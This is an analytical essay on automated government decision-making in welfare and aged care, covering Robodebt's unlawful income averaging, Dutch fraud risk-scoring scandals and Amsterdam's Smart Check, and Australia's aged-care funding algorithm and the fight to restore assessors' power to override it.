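In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, the same as the number of files its staff used to review in a year. By January the press was reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, and one report described a young man's suicide. The Royal Commission considered that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at this point, but ministers attacked the critics instead.

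The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry and asked whether the scheme was legal. Social Services gave him a new in-house opinion that averaging was acceptable "as a last resort". The opinion cited no statute or case. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion and falsely claimed that Human Services had since changed the process to deal with the problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary in Social Services, had intentionally misled him, and that this too was serious corrupt conduct. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts from the information available, but he did not address whether it was legal. Ministers nevertheless cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

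Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set debts aside because an average could not show what a person had earned. The overview in barnoldlaw explains why these rulings changed so little. Human Services disagreed with them and should have referred them to Social Services to consider an appeal to a higher tier. Human Services complied with the ruling in each case but kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so few outsiders could notice the pattern.

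In a 2018 ruling, one tribunal member relied on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, that criticised averaging on legal grounds. The ruling finally led Social Services to consult an outside law firm, Clayton Utz. In August 2018 the firm advised in a draft opinion that the law did not permit averaging, but the department did not have the opinion finalised or act on it.

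The scheme ended after two recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, Masterton, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But it also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who concluded in September that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government settled the second case, Amato, and the court declared the same. On 19 November 2019, the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income, about five years after the first legal warning from within government.

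### What people got back

On the same day, recipients began a class action on behalf of everyone affected. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on the claim that it had unjustly enriched itself. The government then announced that it would refund what people had paid and cancel the remaining debts. The Royal Commission put the refunds at A$746 million, to some 381,000 people, and the debts written off at A$1.751 billion. Beach's totals are slightly higher. He put all the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, so the written-off total probably includes the refunded debts, and adding the two figures would count them twice.

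In June 2021 another Federal Court judge, Bernard Murphy, approved a A$112 million settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The settlement covered legal costs and interest for some of those affected, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

The claimants' lawyers had agreed to that sum without seeing many of the documents that the Royal Commission later published. Those documents supported the more serious allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Two members of the class action sought to appeal, and in June 2026 Beach set aside the earlier settlement orders and approved a further payment of up to A$548.5 million. Of this, A$475 million is for compensation, including A$35 million for the company that funded the appeal. The rest is for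 legal and administrative costs.

People who paid money they did not owe can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving further loss. They can also ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. For the first time, if the debt contributed to someone's death, people close to that person can claim for their own psychiatric illness. The court expects the last payments by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. Because the case settled, no judge ruled on whether the officials had committed the alleged wrong, though Beach thought the case against them was stronger from 2017 onwards.

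The New Daily (2026) put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Adding the unlawful debts to the two settlements gives almost exactly that sum. If that is how the figure arose, most of the cost is money the government had no right to.

Nobody faces prosecution as a result of the anti-corruption investigation, which could not use key admissions as evidence in a criminal court.

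### Was automation to blame?

One reading is that the harm came from automation. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun notes that Robodebt was not technically AI, but he takes the commission's basic message to be that there should have been a "human in the loop". The old process is evidence for his view, because a compliance officer who had to contact the recipient and obtain pay records would have found that the person in the worked example owed nothing.

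The other reading is that ministers and officials caused the harm, and that automation increased its scale. *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (Murray, Cheong and Paterson, 2023) criticises the algorithm but argues that the best protection is a strong culture of ethics and accountability in public institutions. The scheme's history provides a rough test of this reading. In 2015, before the online system existed, Human Services ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but applied the same bad rule, relying on the employer's figures when a recipient didn't respond. Later, the online system worked so poorly that the department brought in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries, but averaging continued. An agency can therefore bring people back after automating, at least to answer telephones, without giving them any power over the rule.

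The second reading seems closer to the truth, but "scale" understates what automation contributed. Officials could promise such large budget savings from an unlawful method only because a program would do the work that had limited the old reviews to 20,000 files a year. Without automation, averaging might have remained an occasional method that staff often used with the recipient's agreement, as it was before 2015.

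Only two of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme come from its chapter on automated decisions. They ask the government to consider creating a body to audit such systems and a consistent legal framework for them, which Australia is still planning. Publishing the program's rules, as the commission also wanted, would have exposed averaging to outside experts early on. But some of the more routine recommendations might have stopped the scheme sooner. If officials had had to attach legal advice to budget proposals, Cabinet would have seen the 2014 warning. Other recipients could also have relied on the tribunal's important first-tier decisions if it had published them.

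The government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services. The commission made 56 numbered recommendations and an unnumbered one that would make it harder to keep Cabinet documents secret. The government's count appears to omit the unnumbered recommendation, which concerns the kind of document that concealed averaging in 2015.

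In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney expects the reforms to protect individual rights better but to do little about the more powerful structural reasons governments build such systems. His doubts have some basis, since Australia's aged-care assessors now work with an algorithm they cannot overrule.

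## Risk scores for welfare fraud in the Netherlands

Unlike Robodebt's program, which calculated people's debts, the Dutch tax authority's risk model for childcare benefit only selected applications for an official to check. The official then decided what the family would get. Even so, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, found that the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into poverty, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

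### How the model picked a file

Childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay for registered childcare. About 583,000 households received it, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The benefits office, then part of the tax authority, paid the benefit in advance, based on what parents reported, and later reclaimed any overpayment.

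A rules-based system drafted the awards each month. From April 2013 to November 2019, the office ran these drafts through a second program, the risk classification model, before paying. It did the same for rent benefit. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), the junior finance minister, described the model in a letter to parliament. Staff gave it thousands of old applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and the model gave more weight to characteristics that clearly separated the two groups. It then scored every draft from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of drafts scored below 0.2. The office sent officials as many of the highest-scoring drafts as they had time to check.

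The childcare model's inputs included income, existing benefit debts, whether the parent had a partner, the number of children, the type of care and its distance from the family's home. The model also used nationality, and applicants without Dutch nationality received a higher score. The office included this input partly because a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. Staff also said that foreign applicants made more mistakes. As the model's data came to include more correct applications from foreigners, nationality stopped predicting errors, and the office removed it from the childcare model in October 2018.

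The 1,000 highest-scoring childcare applications came disproportionately from people without Dutch nationality, single parents, city residents and households with incomes below €20,000, although nationality alone could not get an application selected. The state secretary attributed the pattern partly to people on low incomes receiving the largest benefits, but could not rule out bias.

The official who received a flagged file knew neither its score nor why the model had flagged it. Hiding the score has some merit, because an official can't defer to a number she hasn't seen. But without the model's reasons, she had nothing specific to investigate. She checked the application against the legal requirements, asked for documents if something seemed wrong, and might find a problem unrelated to what had raised the score. Meanwhile, a new applicant could wait months for the first payment, and existing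 claimants kept their old amount but did not get the increase they had asked for.

Political demands to fight fraud had grown since 2011, and the office had too few people to check every application. The third pressure, competition with other states, played no apparent part.

### Why most flags point to innocent people

Suppose that 100,000 people claim a benefit and 2,000 of them commit fraud. A model flags 5,000 people and catches 1,000 of the fraudsters.

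| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit fraud | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 4,000 | 94,000 | 98,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

Four in five of the flagged people are innocent, even though the model is fairly good. It flags only 4% of honest claimants, and the 5,000 people it flags include about 1,000 fraudsters, compared with about 100 in a random draw of the same size. But honest claimants outnumber fraudsters by 49 to 1, so even a small share of them is a lot of people. If the model caught all 2,000 fraudsters with its 5,000 flags, three in five flagged people would still be innocent.

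An official who has only heard that a file is "high risk" may assume that the claimant is probably dishonest, not knowing that a flagged claimant is probably honest.

The Dutch model seems to have done much better, though it predicted errors rather than fraud, and an error could be very small. It selected nearly 93,000 applications, about 26,000 of them for childcare, and officials cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases, according to *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the benefits office's study of its own checks.

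Some of the apparent errors may also have been cases where applicants did not fully answer the office's letters. In a sample of 600 selected childcare files, the office had asked for documents in 448 cases and received no complete answer in 221. It sent a reminder in only 71 of those cases, although the law required one before the office could stop a benefit. The office fed the results of its checks back into the model as new examples, so the model may partly have learned to recognise people who struggle with paperwork. Some of the new examples came from randomly chosen applications, which would have weakened this effect.

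### How a small mistake became a full repayment

The law and the way the office applied it determined the size of the bills. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. Until the end of 2019, an official could stop and reclaim the benefit if information was missing or the parent had not paid a small part of this contribution, as the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) told parliament in a letter.

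Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000. The benefit covers €10,800, and the parent should pay the remaining €1,200 but pays only €1,100. She might have to repay about €100 under a proportionate rule, but under the strict rule she could owe the full €10,800, which she has already spent on childcare.

Officials sometimes lost documents that parents had sent, which made things worse. The office could also label a parent as having acted with "intent or gross negligence", which could rule out a payment plan. It applied this label in 3,085 of the roughly 26,000 childcare cases that the model had selected. In some periods any debt above a certain amount was enough for the label, so a large debt that resulted from a strict reading of the law could itself count as evidence of bad faith.

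In December 2020, the parliamentary committee whose report led to the cabinet's resignation concluded that the handling of the benefit had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax authority, the legislature that had passed the law, and the administrative courts that had upheld the strict reading of it for years.

### Discrimination by the model and by officials

In 2017, after a tip-off, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens asked the tax authority whether it used nationality to select people for extra checks. The tax authority said it did not, and corrected this answer only in April 2019. In 2020 the regulator concluded that using nationality in the model was discriminatory, and unlawful because a less intrusive method was available. A foreign parent's entitlement depended on lawful residence, and the model had no input for that. The regulator also found discrimination in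 the search for organised fraud, where staff in two investigations had requested data on all applicants of a particular nationality. The regulator fined the tax authority in December 2021.

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) makes the stronger accusation that racial and ethnic discrimination was central to the model's design. Amnesty wants governments to ban data on nationality and ethnicity from risk scores for detecting crime or fraud. The model's inputs clearly support the charge of discrimination by nationality. Racial discrimination is harder to establish from them, because the model treated Dutch citizens with foreign parents as Dutch, even if they had a second nationality.

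Even without nationality, the model's other inputs may have led it to select the same families. Figures published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, show that in 2014 the odds of being selected by the model were 8.39 times as high for people of foreign descent as for everyone else. The ratio was 5.60 for a much simpler method, checking people who received large benefits, and 16.10 for the team that investigated suspected organised fraud. These ratios don't show why people of foreign descent were more likely to be checked, and some of the gap may reflect income. They suggest that removing nationality from the model would have left much of the disparity in place, and that officials investigating fraud could produce a larger one. The model and the fraud investigations were not entirely separate, because the team that helped start those investigations also received the model's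 scores.

A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, criticised the model because it lacked statistically relevant indicators and did not correct for bias. It concluded that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma. It also found that the office had confused the risk of an error with the risk of fraud.

The benefits office's own study, published later that year, compared how officials treated 1,200 files picked by the model and 1,200 picked in other ways. It found no sign that they had treated the model's files more harshly. Two outside professors validated the study, but the office's own staff read the files, and the comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable. The study did not test whether the model had picked the right people. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, the compensation agency had recognised about 5,500 as victims of the affair. That is roughly one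 in six of the nearly 35,000 parents, so most victims' files probably reached officials by another route.

The model therefore seems to have been responsible mainly for which people faced a harsh system and for the delays they experienced. The law and the officials determined how much those people lost. A perfectly fair model would have spread the ruinous bills more evenly across the population without reducing any of them. An official reviewed and decided every selected case, and had the power to approve the benefit.

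The office stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. In July 2020, the office abandoned it for good because the model did not meet European data protection rules. Compensation for parents began the same year.

### The court ruling against SyRI

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a separate system that let public bodies link their data on residents to look for benefit and tax fraud. The social affairs ministry devised it in 2014, and four local authorities used it to draw up lists of suspects, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). Human rights groups and others sued the state.

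The Hague District Court ruled in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the law behind the system violated Article 8 of the convention, which protects private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim that can justify some intrusion into private life, but found that the law did not strike a fair balance between the two, largely because the system was too opaque. The state had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so the court could not verify the state's account of how the system worked. The state also did not have to tell residents that the system had processed their data, which made it hard for them to object. According to the American Society of International Law, Philip Alston, the United Nations expert on extreme poverty, had warned the court about the threat to the human rights of the poorest.

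The court ordered the government to stop using SyRI. It objected to the SyRI law and its lack of safeguards, but left open whether a more transparent system could be acceptable.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications to investigate. Caseworkers made that choice at the time, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher proportion of errors and save €2.4 million a year.

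Smart Check had extensive safeguards. It used a type of model whose predictions people can inspect. The model considered 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The city tested it for bias, gave journalists the code, and consulted outside experts and the Participation Council, a group that included benefit recipients. The council got the city to drop some variables but still wanted the project to end, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

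The city had trained the model on some 3,400 past investigations, and the first version treated applicants without Dutch nationality worse by most measures. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the error rates:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
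| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The last row shows the opposite pattern, with flags on Dutch applicants more likely to be wrong. This can happen because the two groups had different base rates. The figures imply that the city's staff considered about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others worth investigating, though the staff may have been biased. When base rates differ like this, an imperfect model cannot be equally fair on every measure, so somebody has to choose one. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to share the burden of wrongful investigations equally between groups.

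The city then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less. This nearly closed the gap between nationalities on the chosen measure but widened the gap between parents and people without children. In internal tests, the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

In a live pilot of nearly 1,600 applications in the summer of 2023, Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding the applications that deserved scrutiny. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men.

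The city had probably set the threshold too low, which could explain the extra flags. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold might not have fixed the bias. Chance may explain some of the reversal because there were so few applications, but the city could not rule out discrimination.

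The two accounts of the pilot disagree about the caseworkers' role. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model, whereas according to Lighthouse Reports, the model entirely replaced the caseworkers' selection. If the model replaced them, the comparison with caseworkers relies on earlier cases.

Staff wanted about another year to improve Smart Check, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it "very difficult to justify" a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

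### The caseworkers were biased too

The best argument for risk scoring in Amsterdam is that the old process was biased. While building Smart Check, the city measured whom its caseworkers wrongly flagged, which agencies rarely do, and found a bias against women and Dutch nationals. The city went back to this process when it dropped the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the project, told the reporters that going back was also a decision, and the ethics consultant Jiahao Chen asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The city has promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

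An office that cannot check everyone has to choose whom to check. Random selection treats everyone alike, but in the worked example it would catch 100 fraudsters instead of the model's 1,000 and check 4,900 innocent people instead of 4,000. A model is also easier to audit than a caseworker, and an agency can correct the model's errors in one place.

Amsterdam's experience weakens this argument, because the correction worked in testing and failed on new applicants. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart had warned the city that a model could look fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women, for example. The researcher Hilde Weerts makes the related point in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. That seems a better reason to test models without consequences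 for applicants, as Amsterdam did before the pilot, than to prefer caseworkers whom nobody tests.

How an agency treats the people it flags may matter more than how it selects them. The 4,000 innocent people in the example could get a phone call while their payments continue, or go months without money. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied, where a wrong flag would do much less harm.

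The use of risk scores is still unsettled in the Netherlands. At the end of 2024 the benefits office was running a second pilot of a new selection model for rent benefit. In May 2026 a commission called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

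## The Australian aged-care algorithm that assessors cannot overrule

An Australian aged-care assessor may spend three hours with an older man and conclude that he needs a great deal of help, but she cannot change the funding level that an algorithm then assigns him. She has less power than a Dutch official, who could still approve a family's benefit after receiving its file from the childcare-benefit risk model. Australian assessors have lacked this power since 1 November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act took effect and the government launched Support at Home, which subsidises services such as cleaning, food preparation and physiotherapy for older people who want to stay out of residential care.

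### From the interview to a funding level

The assessor works for an organisation under contract to the government. In December 2024 the health department awarded A$1.5 billion in five-year contracts for this work, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. During the interview she fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital form with questions about mobility, cognition, daily living and the person's wider circumstances. If an answer suggests a particular problem, she can also use any of 11 clinically validated scales. The scales in a 2023 trial included tests of mobility and memory, and questionnaires on depression and incontinence.

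An algorithm then works through the answers in three layers. Officials described them in talking points that appear in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal documents released under freedom of information law:

1. The first layer covers what the person can and cannot do.
2. The second covers how well the person's needs are already being met. Two people may both need help to shower, for example, but one of them has a daughter who provides it.
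3. The third adds "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and support.

A person who qualifies for Support at Home gets one of eight funding levels, worth about A$10,700 to A$78,100 a year. The algorithm can also assign someone to a separate programme of basic home support, or classify them as ineligible for ongoing help. A second algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait for the money.

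The audit office calls the funding algorithm rules-based, which is only partly accurate if the term means that people wrote all the rules. The third layer consists of regression equations, whose weights statisticians normally estimate from past cases. The department told assessors that it had built the algorithm on data from over 22,000 assessments.

The assessor can also type notes into free-text fields, but the algorithm doesn't use them. If she writes that the man's wife is about to have surgery and won't be able to lift him, that fact affects his funding only if one of the standard questions also captures it. *What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports that officials defended the fields at a Senate hearing on 1 April 2026. They said the notes help the assessor write a support plan, which sets out how the person might use the funding.

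Formally, a person still makes the decision, because an official called an assessment delegate approves the services and the funding level. At the hearing, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if she could not change the result. Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary in the department, replied that the delegate was a "check and balance" who made sure that the assessor had filled in the tool properly. She said the assessor's own decision was to run the algorithm and confirm that the information accurately represented the person. Under the definitions used for the other cases, this is in effect an automated decision, because nobody judges whether the funding suits the person. It is also close to the stage at which Dutch student-grant officers "merely pressed a button", though the assessor does much more work beforehand.

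### How the override disappeared

Assessors could override the algorithm while the department was developing it. Prototyping began in 2020, and in 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which assessors interviewed actors playing older people. Atkinson told the senators that the override was available in that trial. In 2023 a three-month national trial collected 22,002 assessments.

The department hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review the data from the national trial. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would operate alongside funding assessments in 2024–25, without determining funding directly. It said an important consideration was that a person might still make the final funding decision. Its remit did not include assessing whether the system would work well enough to remove that person. It also advised that such a system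 should run for a period without affecting anyone's funding.

The trial collected little data from some of the assessment tools. Fewer than 3% of participants (under about 660 people) completed each of the scales for incontinence and depression. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because the others had not met the criteria for using them. Assessors also rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them.

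In the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, delivered in May 2024, the government decided to remove the override. Greg Pugh, a senior official in the department, told the hearing only that the decision was "made by government". Assessors seem to have learned of it much later. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that early departmental guidance had promised them an override. HelloCare (2026), a news site for the sector, says the power disappeared at the launch without announcement or public consultation. Lynda Henderson, an aged-care consultant who had served on the working group that helped design the tool, called the result a betrayal of what the group had intended.

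The released documents show that in mid-October 2025 officials were agreeing on dot points about the override. On 31 October, the day before the launch, they planned to publish a new edition of the assessment manual and telephone the assessment organisations about it. Under the new manual, assessors could override the tool only to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. They could not override it to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support.

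Officials also prepared answers to likely questions. One question began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", and asked how anyone could know that the algorithm would get the outcome right. In their answer, officials cited the 22,000 assessments and promised regular monitoring, but did not mention that Taylor Fry had not examined whether the system could do without a human decision-maker. In another answer, they said that assessors could not override the result for First Nations people but should consider using culturally appropriate scales.

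The software kept the override button for the permitted cases. Assessors who used it had to enter a reason, and the department planned to monitor its use and raise any misuse with their employer as part of managing the contract. Australian assessors lost mainly the legal power to override the algorithm, whereas the Dutch prosecutors who dealt with speeding fines had lost both the legal power and the technical means to reduce a fine. The Australian government could therefore probably restore the assessors' power without rebuilding the system.

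The legal basis for the ban is indirect. The Act requires delegates to follow criteria in the Aged Care Rules, and the department reads rule 81-10 as so prescriptive that a delegate cannot approve any ongoing level except the one the algorithm produces. Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, pointed out that the rule doesn't mention overriding. The senator, who sits on the committee that examined the rules for parliament, said nobody had suggested to the committee that guidance would forbid assessors to overrule the result.

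### Equal treatment and individual judgement

The department limited discretion because, Pugh told the senators, people with similar clinical needs often got very different outcomes under the old system, depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of home care packages were approved at level four, then the highest, but the share was as high as 60% in some jurisdictions. He also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

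The regional gap is the better evidence. Some regions may have frailer populations, but only a very large difference in health would explain a gap of that size. The unspent money is harder to interpret, because people also leave funds unspent when they cannot find a provider. But the budget is limited, and money that one person doesn't need could pay for someone else's care. Assessors may find it easy to be generous because they don't meet the other person who could have used the money.

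This explains why a government might want every assessor to start from the same score, but it doesn't explain as well why none may depart from it. The department could have let assessors change a level if they gave written reasons, then audited anyone who did so unusually often. That would have allowed some inconsistency, but also shown the department where experienced people thought the algorithm was wrong. When senators asked how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's results, officials could not tell them.

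Consistency also does little to help people whose condition the algorithm handles badly, because they all get the same bad result. Motor neurone disease can disable a person within months, and according to Liao the tool repeatedly underestimated how urgent such cases were. On 3 June 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with the disease. Under the old system, some assessors would presumably have missed the urgency too, but others would have noticed it and acted.

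Other critics question the measurements. *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*, an expert article published by Open Forum, argues that each of the 11 scales has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. The errors may partly cancel out if one scale overstates a person's needs and another understates them, but they add up if several scales miss the same kind of need. The article's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that no studies show how well the combined assessment predicts the services people go on to use or what happens to them. The tool could therefore score people consistently but too low.

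Two of the three pressures on governments to automate appear in this case. Officials cited the cost of uneven awards, and they wanted control over the assessors who made them. These assessors were the government's own contracted workforce, whereas Robodebt targeted benefit recipients. Officials did not cite the third pressure, competition with other countries.

### What the review figures can show

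An older person who disagrees with the funding level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. Officials gave the Senate figures in April, and Liao reports later figures from early June. Both sets start from 1 November 2025.

| | April 2026 | Early June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for review | About 800 | 989 |
| Finalised | 181 | 606 |
| Decision changed | 24 | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | Not given | 92 |
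| Withdrawn | Not given | 215 |
| No legal standing | Not given | 102 |

There were only 170 requests in all of 2024–25, under the old assessment system. Publicity and confusion about a new programme may explain some of the increase, but the change is large.

In the later figures, the department changed 132 of the 224 decisions that it either affirmed or changed, which is 59%, and 22% of all 606 cases it finalised. The four outcomes in the table add up to 541, so 65 finalised cases are unexplained, and either percentage might change if their results were known. In the April figures, the rate for finalised cases was lower, at 13%, but the department had then finished fewer than a quarter of the requests and may have dealt with the simpler ones first.

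These percentages don't measure the algorithm's error rate. People ask for a review because they think something went wrong, so their cases are likely to contain more errors than the rest. But many people who receive a wrong result never ask, perhaps because they are too ill or don't know that anything is wrong. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace, it would have completed roughly 117,000 in the seven months to early June, and the 132 changed decisions would be about 0.1% of them. This low figure is not reassuring, because it is implausible that everyone with a wrong result asked for a review, or that everyone who asked has received an answer.

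The reviews may not test the algorithm. The April figures cover decisions by assessment organisations under the new Act, and some of those may have had nothing to do with a funding level. A reviewer might also change a decision because the assessor entered an answer wrongly, which would be weak evidence of a flaw in the formula. If rule 81-10 binds the reviewer as tightly as the department thinks it binds the delegate, the reviewer may have to affirm a level that is too low for the person as long as the answers are correct, and the 92 affirmed decisions could include such cases.

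Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, an industry body, had collected more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. These could help identify which conditions the tool misses, but like the reviews, they are not a random sample. A blind reassessment of a random sample would give a better estimate, though the department would need at least two clinicians for each person, because clinicians will sometimes disagree with each other too.

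### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began investigating in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the inquiry and called for human oversight and accessible review. During Robodebt, the Ombudsman's office had reported on the scheme without addressing its legality, but the law was central to the aged-care report, which Anderson published on 26 October.

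He concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. He agreed with the department that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the algorithm's results, but criticised how that law had come about. Orange City Life quoted him as writing that officials had failed to understand important parts of their own legal framework and might still not understand them.

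He also rejected some of the department's evidence that it had tested the tool. The department cited the 22,000 trial assessments from 2023 and the more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had a lot of data but collected it before the present rules took effect, so it doesn't show how the algorithm performs when nobody can change its results.

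Anderson called the tool a "technological black box" because the public could not see how answers became results. A year earlier, an official had written in one of the released emails that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The two statements are compatible because experts could have read the formulas if the department had not withheld some of them. The official noted that the rules set out the first two layers but omitted the regression equations in the third.

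That email referred to a "Rec 17.1", which appears to be the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendation that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms for experts to check. If so, officials were discussing the recommendation about two weeks before they launched the tool without following it. Anderson found that the department had not complied with that recommendation or with the commission's call for a body to audit automated decisions. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, shortly before his report came out. He welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce an assessment result.

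Some of his findings complicate the case for trusting assessors. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, a summary of The Guardian's coverage, reports that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications their contracts required, and had failed to enforce the contracts' quality controls. The department therefore apparently did not know whether every assessor was qualified to judge when to override the algorithm. This is also a problem in the present system, because the algorithm relies on the same assessors for its inputs.

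Anderson's evidence on whether the algorithm's results were clinically appropriate came from complaints. He did not measure how often the results were wrong, though some news reports give the impression that he found many of them inappropriate. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one complaint, in which a woman with a progressive neurological disease faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite substantial needs. Anderson recommended an independent clinical evaluation.

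His most important recommendation was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision if the algorithm's result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation.

### An override or a referral

The Senate had already voted on 2 July 2026 to allow overrides, according to The Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill it passed, sponsored by the opposition senator Anne Ruston, the Greens and Pocock, would let qualified assessors change a result that was wrong in their clinical judgement. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool had been used, and give everyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed the algorithm's result was wrong.

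The governing Labor Party opposed the bill and has a majority in the House of Representatives, which would have to pass it for it to become law. A public petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, accuses the government of blocking the bill there. In August the Senate went further and voted against automated aged-care assessments altogether, as The Greens' *Labor humiliation* reports, but the department continued to use them.

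The government chose to develop its own mechanism. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that Sam Rae, the aged care minister, promised a new form of human oversight as the Senate was passing the bill. In July the government announced that assessors would be able to refer results that appeared wrong to the department. On 16 October it announced a stronger review route for some decisions. This is probably the route for exceptional circumstances that it expects to start in January 2027.

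An override would let the assessor who met the person correct the result before the decision took effect, whereas a referral requires her to persuade someone in the department, who may never meet the person and who works for the organisation that has to stay within the budget. A central team handling referrals can treat similar cases alike and notice recurring faults, but the process will be slower, and much depends on how narrowly the department defines an exceptional case. Craig Gear, head of the Older Persons Advocacy Network, welcomed the July version as "a sensible approach" but wanted independent advocates to take part and the government to clarify how people could appeal.

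The referral route also gives assessors a reason to exaggerate a person's disability. An assessor who thinks a result is too low could describe the person as slightly more disabled and run the tool again. There is no evidence of how often this happens, if at all, but the American doctors who listed outpatients as awaiting a bed were responding to a similar rule. Letting assessors openly override the result with written reasons would at least leave an accurate record.

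Anderson doubted that the referral procedure announced in July was enough, and the Senate committee examining Support at Home agreed in an interim report in November 2026. The committee made 19 recommendations, including immediately changing the law to let clinicians override the algorithms, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. It was also concerned that the government's new mechanism for people with complex needs left too little flexibility during assessments.

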